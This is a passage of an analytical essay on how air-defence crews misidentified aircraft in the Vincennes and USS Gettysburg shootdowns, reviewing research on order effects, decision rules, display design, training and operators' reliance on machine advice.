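Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missile hit. Both the ship's radar and the airliner's altitude signals show this, and crew members on Sides saw it climbing too. Yet the tactical information coordinator told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. He testified that he reported this when it was 11 or perhaps 10 miles away, and again at 9 miles. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

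Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit a story they already believe. Here the story was that an F-14 had taken off to attack the ship. One might expect an attacking aircraft to dive, so the coordinator perceived a dive, misreading a contrary signal as a supporting one.

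Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's range, and listeners may have mistaken the falling numbers for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his display. This is plausible because the airliner was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away. "Twelve" could have meant miles or thousands of feet, and the next range would have sounded like a lower altitude.

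Memory errors may also be part of the explanation. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship's report after the shootdown gave the same figure. Fogarty traced one man's figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling.

There are therefore at least three possible explanations besides scenario fulfilment: swapped numbers, the old track number and a false memory. Scenario fulfilment could also have contributed to any of these mistakes, since a crew that expected a dive would be less likely to question them. Fogarty wrote only that the coordinator "appears" to have distorted the data. The two specialists reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed, and no test could recreate what the coordinator had perceived.

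The recollection of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence is better evidence that expectation changed what people saw. He recalled that the aircraft seemed to veer towards Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar. But the recordings show that Vincennes did not assign an illuminator until after Rogers had turned the firing key, because another operator had not completed the authorisation, so the officer remembered a reaction to something his ship had not yet done. The aircraft's course stayed within about a degree of 210 from the time of the order. Swapped numbers don't explain the officer's mistake, although a faulty memory could.

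The same officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and didn't look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had long worked with his colleagues and trusted them. His failure to check therefore came partly from misplaced trust in people, which is not automation bias and not necessarily confirmation bias.

### What USS Sides concluded

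Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and followed the same aircraft with a less advanced radar. Two of its crew recognised the track as a regular Iranian passenger flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told. Another crew member described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

The captain of Sides, David Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists his reasons as the distance at which the aircraft would pass his ship, the lack of radar emissions, precedent, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason suggests that he had not ruled out an F-14 but thought that even an F-14 would pose no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, he learned only after the shootdown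 that his specialists had correctly identified the civil transponder.

Sides had also locked its fire-control radar on to the aircraft, which didn't react. Fighters often carry receivers that warn the pilot of a radar lock, but airliners normally don't, so the lack of reaction suggested an airliner. The evidence was modest because a determined attacker might also have kept going.

Carlson did not pass on his assessment. Cox says Carlson assumed that Vincennes, with its far better radar, had a clearer picture. That was a reasonable assumption about the radar picture, but the F-14 label had come from an operator's reading of an IFF signal, and better radar did not make that reading more reliable.

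At about 06:51, an officer on Vincennes stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the possibility.

### What Aegis displayed

A common account is that the computer identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew ignored the identification. EBSCO, a reference publisher, states that the IFF system "reported the target as a commercial airliner". Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported soon after the shootdown that leaked findings blamed the operators rather than Aegis.

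Aegis displayed Flight 655 as a climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 code, without identifying it as an airliner. This was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove it was one, because military aircraft used Mode 3 too. The operators had entered the identity on the track, first as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as F-14. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The ship's automatic identification rule was on, but it applied only to aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more.

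Aegis recorded the altitude and the IFF code correctly. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on that information, he "might not have engaged". This supports Kahn and colleagues' view that more trust in the machine would have helped, but only if that meant trusting its measurements, because more trust in the label on its screen would have made things worse.

The displays made those measurements easy to miss. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller consoles. On one large screen, a single line represented a civil air corridor 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers thought airliners always flew along the centreline and took the distance as evidence that it was not an airliner. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude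 on the large screens and an IFF gate that moves with the selected aircraft.

### How much the F-14 label mattered

Crowe argued that the mistaken code was not critical. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way because it was approaching, did not answer, and could have been on a suicide mission. Crowe also doubted that the reports of descent were decisive.

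People can reasonably disagree about how much the F-14 label contributed to the decision to fire. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile, unless it had attacked or shown hostile intent. The task force commander listed the F-14 identification first among his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. But Crist thought the final report, that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Rogers had also held fire at 20 miles, when the aircraft was already labelled an F-14, so the label alone was not enough to persuade him.

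If Crowe was right, the standing order to presume that aircraft from Iran were enemies mattered more than the supervisor's mistake, because the crew would have treated the airliner as an attacker even if the supervisor had read the code correctly.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had been attacking the Houthis in Yemen, who had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. As the aircraft returned, the crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both.

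The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the carrier's strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. It also took no part in planning that day's attack. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that commanders switched some returning strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. People aboard the cruiser later believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

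The crew mistakenly believed that every friendly aircraft was already on the carrier, which implied that anything approaching it was not friendly. They could have discovered the mistake in two main ways, but both were unreliable that night.

Friendly aircraft report their own positions over the Link 16 data network. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the network failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. By that account, it had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, but it had performed poorly for weeks. A restored link can mislead operators who assume that an aircraft missing from it isn't friendly.

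TWZ quotes investigators describing several intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, encrypted Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and the system sometimes could not match replies to tracks in the ships' shared radar picture. A jet could therefore answer correctly and still look as if it had not. The operators on duty did not know that IFF was faulty, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. Investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

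Other sensors were less useful than usual. The cruiser had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

The crew first tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Press accounts of the investigation do not explain exactly how "unknown" became "anti-ship missile". A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile would, and the crew had already faced missiles that night.

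Gettysburg fired its two missiles at about 23:25 GMT. The crew of the first jet, a tanker coming in to land, watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

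Evidence of the mistake reached the strike group's staff within that minute. Their legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly aircraft, on what the display had labelled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and perhaps for the second, since Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. The delay mattered most for any other aircraft still in the air. It also shows that a group can have plain contrary evidence and fail to act on it. Investigators found that some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second engagement.

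### Causes and repairs

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The statement doesn't mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, although both are prominent in press accounts of the full investigation.

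The two explanations are compatible, because faulty equipment removed the evidence that would have identified the jets and poor communication kept the crew from learning about the fault. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But the information was spread among several ships and teams, and the crew on Gettysburg could have used it only if someone had passed it on.

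Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the incident and had begun 15 training initiatives. They also said that the IFF problem affected many ships besides this cruiser. Better software should reduce missing replies, but it won't help a crew that doesn't know when the equipment has failed. The Navy also needs a reliable way to tell operators, particularly those just coming on watch, about faults.

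### The F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command issued a statement on the losses, but the claim that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was responsible comes from a press account. No inquiry appears to be public, so it is impossible to say what identity the pilot or any ground unit had given the jets, where that identity came from, or what evidence against it was available. There is no evidence that an AI system played a part.

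### Where the false identities began

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | Aircraft from Iran are enemies until shown otherwise | All friendly aircraft have landed |
| False identity | F-14, after an operator matched a military code to the wrong track | Anti-ship missile, after the crew had tagged the jets "unknown" |
| Contrary evidence on the ship | A recorded climb, only a Mode 3 code in Aegis, one officer's doubt | A history of IFF and Link 16 faults |
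| Contrary evidence elsewhere | The identification made on Sides | Blue tracks seen by the strike group's staff, a call from the air, a carrier that was about to land the jets |

The crew of Vincennes had false evidence, the military code, and needed to check where it had come from. Gettysburg's crew lacked evidence, as the Patriot battery had when it shot down the Tornado, and needed to know that a friendly jet might also fail to reply. A rule to query every aircraft twice might have helped Vincennes, but it could have misled Gettysburg's crew further, because a second missing reply caused by a faulty system would have seemed to confirm the first.

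In both cases, people outside the ship that fired had better information than its decision-makers. Carlson kept his doubts to himself because he thought the Vincennes crew knew more. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, others sent warnings, but these came too late or had no effect. Sharing more data wouldn't necessarily have solved either problem, since the Vincennes crew was already sharing data when it spread the wrong label. The crews needed a way to send an objection that the other crew had to answer before firing.

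### What an inquiry cannot prove about bias

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the decisive clue more easily than the crew could at the time. Their verdict also depends on which information they judge the crew against. Fogarty judged Rogers on the information "available to and used by" him and called his decision prudent. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain on all the information available to him and found that his decision was not prudent. Rogers might have failed that standard too, because his ship's consoles showed the correct altitude. The different verdicts therefore don't show that one captain was more biased than the other.

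Investigators also study cases because they went wrong. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of the aircraft challenged were airliners. Fogarty did not report how often crews had first suspected an aircraft and then corrected themselves. Suppose 100 crews wrongly label an airliner and 99 of them notice in time. Investigators will find a strong expectation, a wrong label and neglected evidence in the crew that didn't notice, but the other 99 may have had the same expectation. Nobody can tell how much that expectation raised the risk without knowing about those crews.

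The record of what a crew perceived is always incomplete. Fogarty had precise data on where the airliner was, but his list of the circuits Vincennes recorded doesn't include the internal one that carried the reports of descent. He had to rely on witnesses, whose interviews began three days after the shootdown, when they knew they had killed civilians. The altitude of 7,800 feet shows how easily witnesses could mix a detail from after the shot into their memory of the moments before it. The public has only a redacted version of the Gettysburg investigation.

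It is hard to tell whether Rogers himself was biased. He held fire at 20 miles, and Crist says he did so because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. He therefore gave weight to evidence against an F-14 attack, which a fully biased captain would not have done. When he fired a minute or two later, he may have become more certain of an attack because he believed the reports that the aircraft was descending. Or he may have been no surer than before but out of time, because his missiles became less reliable at close range. Only the first explanation would involve misreading the evidence. To determine which was right, Fogarty would have needed to know how likely Rogers thought an attack was at 20 miles and again when he fired, and nobody had asked him at the time.

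## How operators read evidence once they expect an identity

In a simulator, researchers can ask officers at each moment how likely they think an attack is, which nobody did aboard the Vincennes. Researchers also control what evidence a crew receives and when, so they can give two crews the same facts in opposite orders. Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way, so if the crews reach different conclusions, at least one of them has probably given some of the evidence the wrong weight.

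### The same facts in opposite orders

Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, applied this method to the US Army's Patriot crews. A short report, *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995), describes an experiment with Patriot officers on the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions depending on the order in which they received the same information.

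The order of evidence doesn't always matter, and when it does, either the early or the late evidence may dominate. Psychologists call it primacy when early evidence has too much influence and recency when late evidence does. Confirmation bias should produce primacy, because the first facts create an expectation and operators read later facts to fit it. A crew that shows recency has the opposite problem and gives up its first view too easily.

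### Why late evidence might dominate

The Patriot researchers tested the belief-adjustment model of the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which predicts recency. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the model in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people start from their current belief, called the anchor, and adjust it after each new piece of evidence. The larger the anchor, the more the same piece of contrary evidence reduces it.

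In a simple version of the model, belief that an aircraft is hostile runs from 0 to 1 and each cue has a strength *s*:

after a hostile cue: new belief = old belief + *s* × (1 − old belief)

after a friendly cue: new belief = old belief − *s* × old belief

Suppose an officer thinks a contact is 50% likely to be hostile, then receives one hostile and one friendly cue, each with a strength of 0.5. For comparison, suppose the proper likelihood ratios are 3 for the hostile cue and 1/3 for the friendly one, so the cues should cancel out.

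| Order of the cues | Bayes' rule | Belief-adjustment model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, then friendly | 50% → 75% → 50% | 50% → 75% → 37.5% |
| Friendly, then hostile | 50% → 25% → 50% | 50% → 25% → 62.5% |

The model matches Bayes' rule after the first cue but overshoots it after the second, so the later cue has more influence on the final belief. The 25-point gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the cues' strengths, 0.5 × 0.5, regardless of the officer's initial belief. Two cues with strengths of 0.1 would produce a gap of one point. If the model is right, order matters most when strong cues conflict.

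The model also implies that the most confident officers are the easiest to sway. An officer who is 90% sure that an aircraft is hostile becomes only 45% sure after the friendly cue, whereas Bayes' rule gives 75%. This is the opposite of confirmation bias, which should make a confident officer less responsive to contrary evidence.

The effect of order may also depend on when people give their judgement. According to *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), the model predicts recency if people give a new estimate after each piece of evidence, but primacy if they give only one estimate at the end. In the paper's experiment, physicians read about a patient and estimated the probabilities of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when the patient's history of lung cancer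 came at the end of the case than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared whether the physicians gave one estimate or several, and more experienced physicians showed it too.

### Explaining new evidence away

The model predicts that when people receive a short series of conflicting facts, the latest information will influence them most. In research that Adelman's team published in 1996, Patriot officers were instead influenced most by early information. In the model, a cue has a fixed meaning, and people give it too much or too little weight. The model does not account for people deciding that the cue means something else.

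Adelman (1997), in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on Order Effects*, drew on the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's theory of explanation-based reasoning. He proposed that officers build an explanation of what the aircraft is doing and fit new facts into it. They keep their early view if they can explain away the latest conflicting fact (primacy) and abandon it if they can't (recency). The Patriot results supported this account for experienced personnel working alone and in pairs.

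An invented example shows how the same habit could produce either effect, or neither. An officer receives one fact that suggests a friend and one that suggests an enemy. For simplicity, the officer either dismisses the second fact completely or bases the identification on it alone.

| Which facts can the officer explain away? | Conclusion if the friendly fact comes first | Conclusion if the hostile fact comes first | Order effect |
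|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Friend | Hostile | Primacy |
| Neither | Hostile | Friend | Recency |
| Only the hostile one | Friend | Friend | None |

The first row might apply to an aircraft that flies along a return corridor for friendly jets but doesn't answer IFF. The missing reply looks like a broken transponder to an operator who learns of the corridor first, but an operator who learns of the missing reply first sees what looks like an attacker hiding in the corridor. If the evidence is a valid encrypted reply instead of the corridor, it is very hard to explain away, and the case moves to the third row. An officer could therefore seem stubborn about one aircraft and fickle about the next while reasoning the same way about both.

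A crew should give a suspicious fact some weight even when it has an innocent explanation. Such explanations are often reasonable, since transponders do break. Suppose a crew is 95% sure that a jet is friendly. The jet leaves the corridor, which 20% of friendly jets and 60% of hostile ones do. It then fails to answer IFF, which happens with 30% of friendly jets and 90% of hostile ones. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the jet being hostile. After the first, the crew should still be 86% sure that the jet is friendly, so "he's avoiding bad weather" is probably right. After both, the probability that the jet is hostile should have risen from 5% to 32%. If the crew dismisses each fact because it has a plausible excuse, its estimate stays at 5%.

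Adelman's results suggest that trained crews reinterpret contrary evidence, much as people misread signals in Rabin and Schrag's model. The results also cast doubt on having a second person watch the same screen as a safeguard, because two people who follow a track together receive the facts in the same order and can accept the same explanation. A colleague who hears the facts later, in a different order, might be a better check.

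### Whether the order effects are expertise

A good defence of experienced officers is that they recognise patterns, and the order of events is part of a pattern. A jet that climbs and then dives towards a ship may be attacking, whereas one that dives and then climbs away may have broken off. An officer who treats the two jets alike because they made the same manoeuvres is ignoring information. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the sequence is itself evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

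This reply works if the researchers changed the order in which an aircraft did things. It works much less well if they changed the order in which an officer learned things, such as whether the officer heard about the aircraft's transponder before or after hearing which airfield it came from. To separate the two, an experimenter could show the time of each event on the screen, keep those times fixed, and vary only the order in which the officer reads about the events. If the officer's conclusion still changed, pattern recognition would do little to justify the change.

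Other laboratory work makes it less likely that expertise alone explains the Patriot results. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (2013), Miller, DeKay and colleagues take it as established that people evaluate new information in favour of whichever option is leading during a decision. Their three studies used hypothetical risky choices, in which participants had no long experience of radar tracks to draw on. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on military experience, although experience could strengthen or weaken it.

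However, not all biases found in the laboratory carry over to professionals. In a 2001 study in *Human Factors*, Perrin and colleagues had US Navy officers defend a simulated ship and found no effect from framing, the way a choice's possible outcomes are described. Showing that a particular bias affects air defence crews therefore requires testing it on crews, not just on students.

### From the simulator to combat

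The Patriot experiments are unusually relevant to combat in one respect, because the participants were real air defence officers using simulators of their own system. The experiments are good evidence that competent people can reach different conclusions from the same facts, though they don't reliably indicate how often this happens in war.

Officers in a simulator exercise expect to see attackers, because an exercise without any would have little purpose, whereas nearly all the traffic over Iraq in 2003 was friendly. An officer may be quick to explain away signs of a friendly aircraft during an exercise, but much slower to do so after months of watching friendly jets return. Those quiet months could also teach a crew to explain away signs of an attack.

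Fear and responsibility are also hard to simulate. They could make a crew cling to its first answer or check more carefully, and the order experiments don't show which. Experimenters who use the belief-adjustment model ask participants for a new probability after each fact, which no crew has to give in a real engagement. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the physicians showed the same order effect with and without the repeated questions, but they were reading a case history without the stress of being under attack.

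The evidence is also old. The main results come from the 1990s, and no one appears to have replicated the Patriot order experiments in 2020 or later. Human reasoning has presumably not changed much since the 1990s, but consoles, software and training have, and any of these could alter which facts a crew sees first.

### One cue, a tally or Bayes' rule

The rule a crew uses to combine cues can lead it to ignore contrary evidence without reinterpreting it. *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification* (Bryant, 2009), a report for Canada's defence research agency, compared several such rules. Take-the-best-for-classification relies on the single most informative cue. An additive rule sums the cues for each side, with or without weights. A Bayesian strategy calculates the probabilities of "friend" and "foe" from the whole pattern of cues.

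A researcher can't see which rule a person uses, but can infer it from the person's answers when the rules give different ones. Here are two invented objects, each with one strong hostile cue and two weaker friendly cues. Without the cues, each object is equally likely to be friend or foe.

| | Likelihood ratio of the hostile cue | Likelihood ratio of each friendly cue | Best single cue | Unweighted tally | Bayes' rule |
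|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 4 | 1/3 | Foe | Friend | Friend (31% foe) |
| Object B | 12 | 1/3 | Foe | Friend | Foe (57% foe) |

Someone who calls both A and B foes is probably relying on one cue, and someone who calls both friends is probably counting cues. Only someone who classifies them differently is weighing the cues properly. A weighted sum can do this too, and it always gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the cues are independent and the weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios.

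Bryant's participants first learned to tell friends from foes by cues that were informative but not certain. They then classified targets for which the rules gave conflicting answers. In the first experiment, substantial numbers followed each of three rules: the single cue, the unweighted tally and the Bayesian strategy. Whether the cues came as text or pictures made no significant difference to which rule people followed, although Bryant had thought that pictures might encourage them to combine cues because a picture can be taken in all at once, while text is read in sequence. The second experiment varied how long people saw each picture, which did not affect their choice of rule either.

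The set of targets made a very large difference. In one set, the most informative cue was the uniform, which was also the most noticeable. In the other it was the helmet, which people noticed less. Bryant suggests that people rely on a single cue when the most informative one is also conspicuous, and otherwise consider all the cues. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it for a result he did not expect and left it for later research to test.

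If Bryant's suggestion is right, display designers influence how operators reason as well as what they see. Making one cue bright red could lead an operator who would otherwise weigh several cues to check only that one. Relying on that cue alone would be fine if it were a valid encrypted IFF reply, but dangerous if it were the absence of a reply.

An officer who relies only on the best cue can miss a lot of contrary evidence without showing confirmation bias. If that cue points to "friend", they say "friend", regardless of what they expected. Once they have all the cues, their final answer also doesn't depend on the order in which the cues arrived, so a pure single-cue rule can't explain why order affected Patriot officers' judgments.

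The US Navy officers described earlier seem to have used a mixture. Liebhaber and Feher found that specific cues influenced them more than the overall pattern did. A conflict in just one of the six most important cues was likely to change their threat rating, even while they kept assuming the same type of aircraft. So an officer could still think "airliner" while growing more worried about it. In Liebhaber and Feher's model, an officer checks those six cues first and looks at others only if one of the six doesn't match expectations. This saves time, but an attacker who can imitate an airliner on all six cues will escape the closer look.

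### Displays that set out both sides

The Navy began its programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) after the Vincennes shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report the programme's findings on how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who direct the defence together, assess a situation. About 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something familiar, and another 12% involved building a new explanation for it. When choosing what to do, they nearly always picked a known tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

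In baseline tests with existing displays, experienced teams mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some teams kept their first threat assessment through the whole scenario regardless of later information. Morrison and colleagues call this a framing error and reserve "confirmation bias" for judging a track by information that isn't about it, such as old intelligence or the behaviour of similar tracks. But the term better fits holding on to an assessment despite contrary evidence, while using old intelligence may just mean having an outdated prior.

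The team then built a prototype display. One panel plotted the aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers didn't have to remember them. The designers meant another panel, called Basis for Assessment, particularly to counter confirmation bias. It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was still unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept the assessment. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. Officers could also see how well the evidence fitted "threat", "non-threat" or "unknown".

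Eight expert teams tried the prototype in four simulated peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous tracks. Each team ran two scenarios with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. Five independent experts decided which tracks were critical.

| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks that teams named early and midway | More |
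| Critical tracks that teams named late | No detectable difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings to aircraft and illumination by fire-control radar | No detectable difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical tracks | No detectable difference |

These are useful gains, especially since the teams had little practice with the display. Officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. But none of the measures shows whether teams were less likely to treat a harmless aircraft as hostile. More defensive actions could mean that teams recognised threats sooner or that they became more willing to act in general. Warnings and illumination did not also increase, which is mildly reassuring.

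The experiment also does not show that listing evidence for and against an identity works, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each panel separately. Officers said that the Basis for Assessment panel helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friends and neutrals. However, they spent more time on the panels that showed current data, past movements and planned responses. Those panels may account for much of the improvement, since officers who can see an aircraft's altitude history don't have to rely on a shouted number.

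Lists of evidence could also mislead people who count the items without weighting them, as some of Bryant's participants did. Suppose five weak signs suggest that an aircraft is hostile, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and one valid encrypted reply is 50 times as probable from a friend. A count favours "hostile" by five to one, although the combined evidence favours "friend" by about 20 to 1. A display should therefore show how strong each item is, and ideally how common each kind of aircraft is in the area.

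The Navy later did more work on the panel because experienced users found its method of ranking threats too simple. Liebhaber and Feher's guidelines draw on earlier interviews in which officers had asked for base rates, raw data they could verify, and a way to compare alternative hypotheses. The guidelines recommend showing the threat rating as high, medium or low, because officers distrusted numbers that looked more precise than the judgement behind them. Words avoid that false precision, but two officers may read "medium" as quite different probabilities without noticing that they disagree. The guidelines also recommend showing the rating's history, which is a good idea because it would let an officer see that a rating had stayed high while the evidence changed.

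### Training people to doubt an assessment

Training is meant to change how people handle conflicting evidence on any display. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (1996), Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested a 90-minute course on US Army officers. In the first half, each officer recalled an assessment they had been completely confident about. The "crystal ball" technique then forced them to come up with other assessments, which exposed assumptions they hadn't known they were making. In the second half, they recalled a time they had been surprised and practised either reinterpreting the conflicting information or building a new account of the situation to fit it.

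Cohen and colleagues suggest that later training could also cover when to question an assessment. Under what they call the quick test, further doubt is worthwhile only if there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar or problematic. A mistake by an air defence crew would usually have serious consequences, but the crew often doesn't have time for further doubt.

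The researchers measured the course's effect with a scenario about the invasion of an island, not about identifying aircraft. They compared 29 trained officers with 8 untrained ones. The officers rated how far they agreed with an assessment, read new information, rated their agreement again and explained both ratings in writing.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the training made officers' arguments more accurate, but the results are more mixed. Trained officers wrote significantly fewer neutral statements, so more of what they wrote addressed whether the assessment was right. But they didn't produce significantly more arguments, and the overall quality of their arguments wasn't significantly better. On one problem, their ratings were closer to those of subject-matter experts than the control group's were.

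The officers' bias went in both directions. On two problems, they tended to read new information as supporting what they already thought, and on two others as contradicting it. Training appeared to moderate both tendencies, which is desirable because simply telling people to take contrary evidence more seriously would make the second tendency worse. The results also fit the Patriot findings, where the direction of the error depended on the facts.

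The experiment had only eight officers in its control group, so it could reliably detect only very large effects, of more than about one standard deviation. Its failures to find a difference are therefore weak evidence that the training did nothing. The differences it did find also need caution, because they appeared on selected problems, and analysing many problems separately will produce some differences by chance. The training did not make officers less confident overall or oversensitive to every new report, the obvious ways such a course could do harm.

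Half of the course could cause trouble in air defence, because practice in reinterpreting conflicting information is also practice in explaining it away. Cohen and colleagues describe a helicopter crew who can't find some of the outposts on their map and blame the snow. They then blame shadows for the odd shape of the hills, and land in enemy territory. Such a crew needs more help keeping count of the explanations they have already used than inventing new ones.

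The Army later produced a course specifically for Patriot, which Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings developed partly in response to the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 (*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, 2017). It runs on an ordinary desktop computer and teaches new crew members how experts deal with unclear situations. The designers drew on interviews with experienced Patriot personnel for events that force a crew to decide, and built these into a fictional air defence mission over the south-eastern United States, using only unclassified material.

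Soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, then tried the training and rated their own skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and significantly in 6. They also found the training engaging, which suggests that a unit can practise this kind of judgement without a classified simulator. But people who have just finished a course they enjoyed may well overestimate what they learned. Higher self-ratings of decision-making don't show that a soldier would misidentify fewer aircraft at a real console.

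Novices can gain only so much by learning to think like experts. Experienced personnel in Adelman's experiments drew different conclusions from the same facts. A training system built on expert judgement can pass on experts' knowledge of tactics and equipment, but it may also pass on their habit of explaining away evidence. To counter this, instructors could give two trainees the same track with the facts in opposite orders and have them compare answers.

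## What machine advice does to an operator's judgement

A decision-support system gives operators advice as well as facts. The advice is usually an identity or an action. It can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
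| **Advice is wrong** | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

The errors are only "possible" biases, because one bad outcome doesn't prove either automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion means relying on a machine less than its accuracy warrants. Suppose software that identifies 80% of aircraft correctly labels an aircraft "hostile" when the operator thinks it is friendly. If the operator was 70% sure, their confidence should drop to 37%, and they should accept the advice. If they were 90% sure, it should drop only to 69%, and they should stick with "friendly". This assumes that the operator and the software used independent evidence, and that mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one would be as bad as the reverse. An operator who has good reason to be 90% sure will therefore sometimes reject correct advice without being averse to algorithms.

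A bias towards accepting the software's advice can cause the same accidents as a bias towards rejecting it. An operator may shoot down an airliner after accepting a wrong "hostile" label or rejecting a correct "friend" label. An operator may also let an attacker through after accepting a wrong "friend" label or rejecting a correct "hostile" one. Telling operators to trust the software less is therefore not a reliable way to protect friendly aircraft.

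### Advice that agrees with the operator

Confirmation bias depends on whether the advice matches what the operator already expected, which the four outcomes leave out. A biased operator accepts matching advice without checking it and finds reasons to dismiss the rest.

| Operator's expectation | Advice | What a biased operator does | How it looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts it unchecked | Correct use |
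| Right | Wrong | Dismisses it | Good judgement |
| Wrong | Right | Dismisses it | Algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Accepts it unchecked | Automation bias |

Investigators who know only the software's advice and the operator's final decision could find automation bias in one operator and algorithm aversion in another, even though both followed their prior expectations. They might then recommend that the first operator trust the software less and the second trust it more, but neither change would address the influence of those expectations.

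To separate these biases, we need to know how much the advice changed the operator's confidence. If the operator is 70% sure that an aircraft is friendly, advice from the 80% accurate software should raise that to 90% if it agrees and lower it to 37% if it disagrees. An operator who moves to 95% and 55% instead has given too much weight to agreeing advice and too little to contrary advice. In the two largest recent experiments on military identification, participants answered only "friend" or "enemy", so the results show when people changed their minds but not when agreement made them overconfident.

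### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised five times with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft.

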